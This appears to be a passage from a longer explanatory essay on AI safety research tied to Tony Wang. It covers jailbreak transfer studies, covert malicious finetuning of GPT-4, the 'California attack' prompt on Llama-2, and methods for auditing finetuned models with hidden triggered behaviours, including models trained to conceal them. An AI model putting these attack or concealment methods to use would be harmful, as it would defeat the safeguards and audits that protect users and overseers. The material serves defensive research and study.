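An adversary can learn from a huge number of Go games because a fixed rule decides who won each one. No such rule decides whether a language model's answer is harmful. An automatic grader is a poor substitute in a study of defences, because a defender can use the same grader as a filter and be guaranteed a perfect score. Wang and colleagues therefore used human judges from among themselves, and at least two had to agree on borderline cases. Since the judges couldn't read every answer, they used a list of telltale words to pick out those most likely to be harmful. Some of the attack success rates are therefore lower limits, and a zero may mean only that the judges found no harmful answers among those they read.

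The contrast with Go is a little less sharp than it sounds, because the pass-adversary's wins are disputed. Go has always had a reliable rule for deciding who won, but KataGo is still vulnerable. The rule is of limited help in defence because it gives a result only at the end of the game, when KataGo can't take back the losing move. A chatbot's developer can hold back an answer until a classifier has checked it, so a fast and reliable classifier for harm would come close to solving the bomb problem.

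Win rates and jailbreak rates also aren't directly comparable. A Go program that loses 4% of its games to an adversary is still useful for practice. But if a chatbot gives dangerous instructions even once in 500 attempts, whoever gets them can pass them on. A Go program also has to play, while a chatbot can become safer by refusing more requests, though this makes it less useful to honest users.

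### Attackers who adapt

Later work on language models used a method similar to the nine rounds in Go. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training one model to write attacks and another to resist them. This reduced the success rates of four attacks that adapt to their target from 45–62% to 7–25%. The defence worked best against attacks written in readable language, which were its main target. An attack that uses optimised strings of characters still succeeded 25% of the time, slightly more than the 23% under an earlier training method. A determined attacker would still have a good chance of succeeding after several tries.

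*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injections against AI agents, gives a general reason to expect this. Its attack program searches for attacks that get past the current defence, so when a developer retrains a detector on the attacks it missed, the program can search again for ones that get past the new detector. The strongest defences in its tests restricted where an agent may get the information it passes to its tools, such as the address for an email, instead of trying to recognise malicious text. This suits an agent that reads untrusted web pages for an honest user, but it helps less with the bomb problem, where the user is the attacker and the answer itself is harmful.

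### Attacks that carry over between models

An attacker who can't inspect a commercial model might develop an attack on an open one and hope it works on both. The original Go adversary won a few percent of its games against programs it hadn't been trained against. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether attacks transfer in this way between models that read both images and text. Wang was one of 16 authors on the paper, which later appeared at the ICLR 2025 conference.

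They used more than 40 open models, 18 of which they built themselves. For each attack, they repeatedly adjusted an image to make the target model more likely to give harmful answers to a range of requests, then tested the image on other models. The image always worked on the target model, whether or not that model's language component had had safety training. It had almost no effect on the others, even those with the same language component or the same image-reading component. Designing one image against eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking a single model, and that image also failed on models outside the group.

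The exceptions involved closely related models. Four models started from identical weights, and three of them then trained on extra data. An image designed for the fourth raised the harmfulness scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the fourth itself. Images also worked on slightly later versions of the same model, but the effect faded as training continued. An image designed against eight very similar models together worked almost perfectly on a ninth. Even this failed on a model whose developers had joined its image-reading and language components in a separate first stage of training, so the connection between those components probably matters.

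Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images simply offer too many ways to succeed. A text attack of 20 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, has roughly $10^{100}$ possible versions. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each, which gives

$$256^{512\times512\times3}\approx10^{2{,}000{,}000}$$

possibilities. With that much freedom, the search can quickly find an image that exploits peculiarities of one model, or of eight, and has no effect elsewhere. They did not test this explanation directly.

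The study's negative result is broad, but it covers only the ways of designing images that the team had the resources to try. The team says that better attacks may transfer, and it has no exact definition of "highly similar". It also relied mainly on another language model, Claude 3 Opus, to score how harmful the answers were. Claude could misjudge individual answers, but it would have to miss a great many harmful ones to hide widespread transfer. The practical concern for a developer is publishing many models closely related to a private one, because an attacker would need those models to target it.

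A company can also give attackers an opening by letting customers finetune its model. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024), including Wang as fourth author, showed that an attacker could use such a service to undermine GPT-4's safeguards without being detected by the checks they tested.

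## Explaining what language models do inside

Developers have a reason to examine the model itself, because a finetuning attack can leave no readable sign in the training data. Wang worked with Shavit on two projects that did this, and was a joint lead author on both. In 2023 they tried to trace one small behaviour through a language model, part by part, and mostly failed. In 2025 they trained a model to describe in words how finetuning had changed it.

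### Forbidden Facts

In the 2023 project *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Miles Wang, Kaivalya Hariharan and Shavit investigated how a language model resolves a conflict between two aims. Developers train chatbots to be both helpful and harmless, but jailbreaks show that developers can't reliably control which aim a chatbot follows. The team studied a much simpler conflict in Llama-2, an open model from Meta. They told it to answer truthfully in one word but never to say "California", then had it complete the sentence "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". For comparison, they forbade a wrong answer such as "Florida", which creates no conflict.

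They built many such prompts and kept only those based on facts Llama-2 could recall. On average, the odds of the right answer were more than 1,000 times lower when the prompt forbade it than when the prompt forbade a wrong answer. The team set out to explain this suppression.

Each part of Llama-2 adds a list of numbers, or vector, to a running total, and the model chooses its next word from the total at the end of the prompt. If $r_i$ is the vector from part $i$, the probabilities of all the possible next words are

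$$p=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(\sum_i r_i\Big)\Big).$$

Here Norm rescales the total, the matrix $W_U$ turns it into a score for each word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the version of Llama-2 with 7 billion weights, the total is the sum of 1,057 vectors. One represents the prompt's last word, 1,024 come from attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and 32 come from MLPs, small networks that process the information gathered so far. Anything Llama-2 does to suppress a word must ultimately act through these vectors.

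To rank the parts, the team swapped one part's vector between the two versions of a prompt, left the others alone and measured how far the odds of the right answer moved. The swap captures only what a part adds directly to the total, so it misses any influence through later parts. They measured the change in log-odds,

$$\Delta=\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}-\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities of the right answer before and after. A rise from 99% to 99.9999% looks tiny as a difference in probability, but it multiplies the odds by about 10,000. Log-odds also add up when influences are independent, and the parts turned out to be somewhat independent.

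The team then swapped more and more parts at once. About 35 parts (28 attention heads and seven MLPs) were enough to account for the suppression. The team set the MLPs aside because there was little earlier work on interpreting them. The heads differed in which words they attended to and what they did with them, and even the strongest relied on crude rules that didn't reliably suppress the right word. The team gave up on a full explanation and wrote a workshop paper.

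So the 35 parts show where the suppression happens but not how it works, much as Pelrine's comparison of board positions had identified a few channels in KataGo without explaining its mistake. Late in the project, the team also discovered that their software had been converting Llama-2 incorrectly. Nobody had noticed because the faulty copies still produced sensible text. Rerunning the experiments with corrected code gave essentially the same results.

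### The California Attack

Some of the heads suppressed any word they attended to, whether or not the prompt had forbidden it. The team searched for the words these heads attended to most strongly and used them to write misleading prompts. In the best-known example, the forbidden word is "floor", and Llama-2 correctly answers "California". But if the instructions describe the model as "an obedient assistant from California", it answers "Bay". The added phrase should make no difference, but the heads attend to "California" in it and suppress the right answer.

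The attack also worked on the version with 13 billion weights. The team found no equivalent for two versions of ChatGPT or for the 70-billion version, which they didn't try very hard to attack. A forum reader asked why the model answered "Bay". Wang guessed in *All of Tony Wang's Comments + Replies* that it was the model's second most likely answer. The team's own copy of Llama-2 fit this theory, because it switched to "San Francisco", its second most likely answer. But Wang also mentioned a prompt that didn't fit, and the team never worked out why their copy and an online one behaved differently.

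The team took the attack as evidence that word suppression might be computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can fully predict it without running the whole model. If so, no short explanation of it could be complete. They called this a conjecture and acknowledged that irreducibility is notoriously hard to prove. They also noted that the larger models may have resisted the attack because they suppress words more cleanly.

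One commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the attack. The team had studied the heads, found a crude rule and used it to predict a mistake, and the commenter thought a successful explanation should make such predictions possible.

Wang replied that the commenter was entirely right if "understanding" means predicting some non-trivial aspects of a model's behaviour. But it could also mean having a description that always predicts the most likely next word and fits in a 100-page paper. Wang thought the attack was evidence against that kind of understanding, because the attack works on some prompts and fails on others, and Wang didn't believe the rule separating those prompts could fit in 100 pages. Wang also admitted that the paper had described the heads' behaviour slightly wrongly, and the team corrected the description.

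The commenter has the stronger case about what the experiment showed. The attack rules out the simple explanation that Llama-2 finds the forbidden word and lowers its probability. It doesn't show that no manageable description exists, because the team didn't try to write one. A model could also fail Wang's stricter standard and still be predictable enough for most purposes.

Wang's practical conclusion is more convincing. He argued that "understanding" is too vague to be a research goal, so researchers should choose more meaningful targets. The team illustrated this with an imaginary researcher who can trace every calculation behind a successful jailbreak but can't say whether the model is safe. They recommended deciding what an explanation will be used for before looking for it.

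Several parts of Llama-2 consistently made the forbidden word more likely. Wang tentatively called them "Waluigi components", after the idea that training a model to behave one way makes the opposite behaviour easier to bring out. Arthur Conmy, another interpretability researcher, doubted the name because he thought these parts might only adjust the model's confidence, for example by raising a word's probability from 0.001% to 0.1%, and might be unable to make the model say it.

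Another reader suggested that a messy mechanism was unsurprising because forbidding "California" was such an odd request. Wang agreed that the task was unnatural but thought most tasks people give language models are too, since they require a lot of generalisation beyond the training data. Wang hoped for automatic ways to estimate a mechanism's minimum complexity, so that researchers could learn early whether a full explanation is realistic. Counting parts is a poor way to estimate that complexity. The team couldn't fool the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, although it needed 34 parts, about as many as the smallest version's 35.

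### Training a model to describe its own changes

The 2025 project with Goel, Yoon Kim and Shavit studied how to answer, in ordinary language, a question $q$ about how a language model $M$ differs from a finetuned version $M'$. Goel and colleagues call this task WeightDiffQA. Researchers can check a method's answers by choosing the correct answer first and then finetuning a model to make it true, whereas *Forbidden Facts* had no known answer to check against. A good method would also help find hidden behaviours when the finetuning data are secret or too large to read.

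Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, uses a low-rank adapter, a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour while leaving its original weights alone. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapter supplies

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is small. If $W$ is 4,000 by 4,000, it contains 16 million numbers, but a rank-1 adapter for it needs only 8,000.

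The team first chooses a question and thousands of answers to it, such as "What topic were you trained on?" and "Harry Potter". For each answer $y_i$, they ask another language model to write conversations that fit it and finetune a copy of $M$ on them, which gives a model $M_i$. They then train a single adapter $A_M$ that has to work on all of these copies. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

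$$\mathcal{L}(A_M)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_t \log P_{M_i\oplus A_M}\big(y_{i,t}\mid q_i,\,y_{i,<t}\big).$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means attaching the adapter to the model, and $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of the right answer. The loss is low when every copy, with the adapter attached, assigns high probability to its own right answer. All copies get the same question and differ only in their weight diffs, so the adapter can succeed only by using those diffs. Finally, the team attaches the adapter to finetuned models it has never been trained on.

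In the main test, each model was finetuned to bring up a particular topic only after a secret trigger. One model worked basketball into its answers if a message began with the right three-digit "SEP code" and otherwise behaved normally. The team made 4,760 rank-1 weight diffs of this kind, trained the adapter on 4,660 and kept 100 for testing. Another language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic.

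On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the adapter scored 4.76. Asking the finetuned model for its topic scored 1.21, and guessing the topic from its replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. Someone who already knew the trigger could do about as well as the adapter by putting the trigger in front of the 20 questions. When the team replaced the code with an invisible character, the adapter still scored 4.66 with the character at the start of a message and 4.58 with it at a random position. The adapter also worked on diffs of higher rank. When finetuning changed all the weights freely, it did well on Gemma3-4B but less well on Qwen3-4B.

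In the other test, the team finetuned each model on 100 invented news stories about the same event, and the adapter had to produce the event's headline, a whole sentence that appeared in none of the stories. They trained the adapter on 8,760 such diffs and tested it on another 100. It did better than having the finetuned model write a story and another model summarise it. The generated stories contained details that weren't in the headline, and these sometimes ended up in the summary.

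Neither adapter could do the other's job, however.

| Base model | Adapter | Score on hidden topics | Score on headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3-4B | Trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Qwen3-4B | None, simply asking | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Gemma3-4B | Trained on topics | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| Gemma3-4B | Trained on headlines | 1.16 | 4.56 |
| Gemma3-4B | None, simply asking | 1.12 | 1.00 |

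On the unfamiliar task, both adapters did barely better than no adapter. This is a serious limit for an auditing tool, because an auditor usually doesn't know what kind of change to look for. Goel and colleagues blamed the poor results on the small and uniform training data, and expected more varied data to help.

The method also couldn't find the triggers. The team trained new adapters to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, but the adapters got none of 100 codes right on each of five base models. Random guessing would get about 0.5 right out of those 500, so the adapters had learned nothing measurable. The team tentatively explains this by comparing a finetuned model to a program that prints "yes" only if a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. Anyone reading the program can see that it might print "yes", but it is very hard to work out which input would make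 it do so.

Even the good scores come from an easy setting, because each model had one deliberate change, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that such narrow training leaves obvious marks inside a model. The adapter also doesn't prove that its answer is true, and language models make things up. Goel and colleagues published the paper on the method at the ICLR 2026 conference, and Goel (2025) also wrote an MIT thesis on it under Kim's supervision.

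### Later work on the method

Other researchers soon tackled the failure to generalise. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept the basic method but used a model with 70 billion weights and a much wider range of implanted behaviours. They also added a training stage that rewards accurate reports over invented ones. They tested the result on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained not to admit their hidden behaviours. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool. The investigator could make ten guesses per model, and one correct guess counted as a success.

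Goel and colleagues had been partly right about the cause, since more varied training did help, but Shenoy and colleagues found that model size mattered most. On a 14-billion-weight model, going from one kind of training behaviour to five raised the share of correct reports on AuditBench only from 1.9% to 10%, and adding more didn't help further.

They also tried the adapter on the covert finetuning attack that Wang had worked on with Halawi. They built nine models that answer harmful requests written in a cipher. For seven of them, a summary of the adapter's reports identified the loss of refusals at least once in five attempts. The reports never mentioned the cipher, so the adapter again found the behaviour but not its trigger. It also tends to raise false alarms on models that have none of the behaviours it was trained to report, so an auditor can use its answers as leads but not as proof.

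*LoRAcles*, presented at the ICML 2026 conference, describes a separate language model that reads an adapter's weights and answers questions about them. This tool set a new record on AuditBench and was the first with some success at stating triggers. But those triggers depended on meaning, so the result doesn't show that a method can recover an arbitrary code like the ones in Wang's test. The tool also reports false findings and detects only the most prominent changes.

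Wang's team trained each adapter for finetuned versions of one model. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a separate language model to detect hidden triggers from a network's raw weights alone, without requiring the networks to be finetuned from the same original. At a setting that caught 94% of networks with a standard kind of trigger, it also wrongly flagged 20% of clean ones. The networks had only about 2,000 weights each, and feeding in all the weights becomes impractical beyond a few million.

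In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) point out that the earlier studies covered only changes made on purpose, while finetuning a model for a harmless job can weaken its refusals by accident. They collected 213 finetuned models from a public website, measured how each had changed in 13 areas of safety, and trained adapters to report the changes. Their new adapter receives the original model's signal and the change from finetuning separately, which addresses a weakness Goel and colleagues had identified in their own design.

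The new adapter averaged 41.3 out of 100 across several measures of accuracy when both the models and the areas of safety were unfamiliar. The older design scored 35.3, and always giving the most common answer scored 33.7. Yoshida and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal signals. The classifiers scored 36.8 on the same test, but they beat both adapters when only the areas of safety were new. The adapters therefore have no clear advantage at telling safer models from riskier ones. But unlike the classifiers, they can describe a change in words, and the new design wrote better descriptions than the old one in every test.
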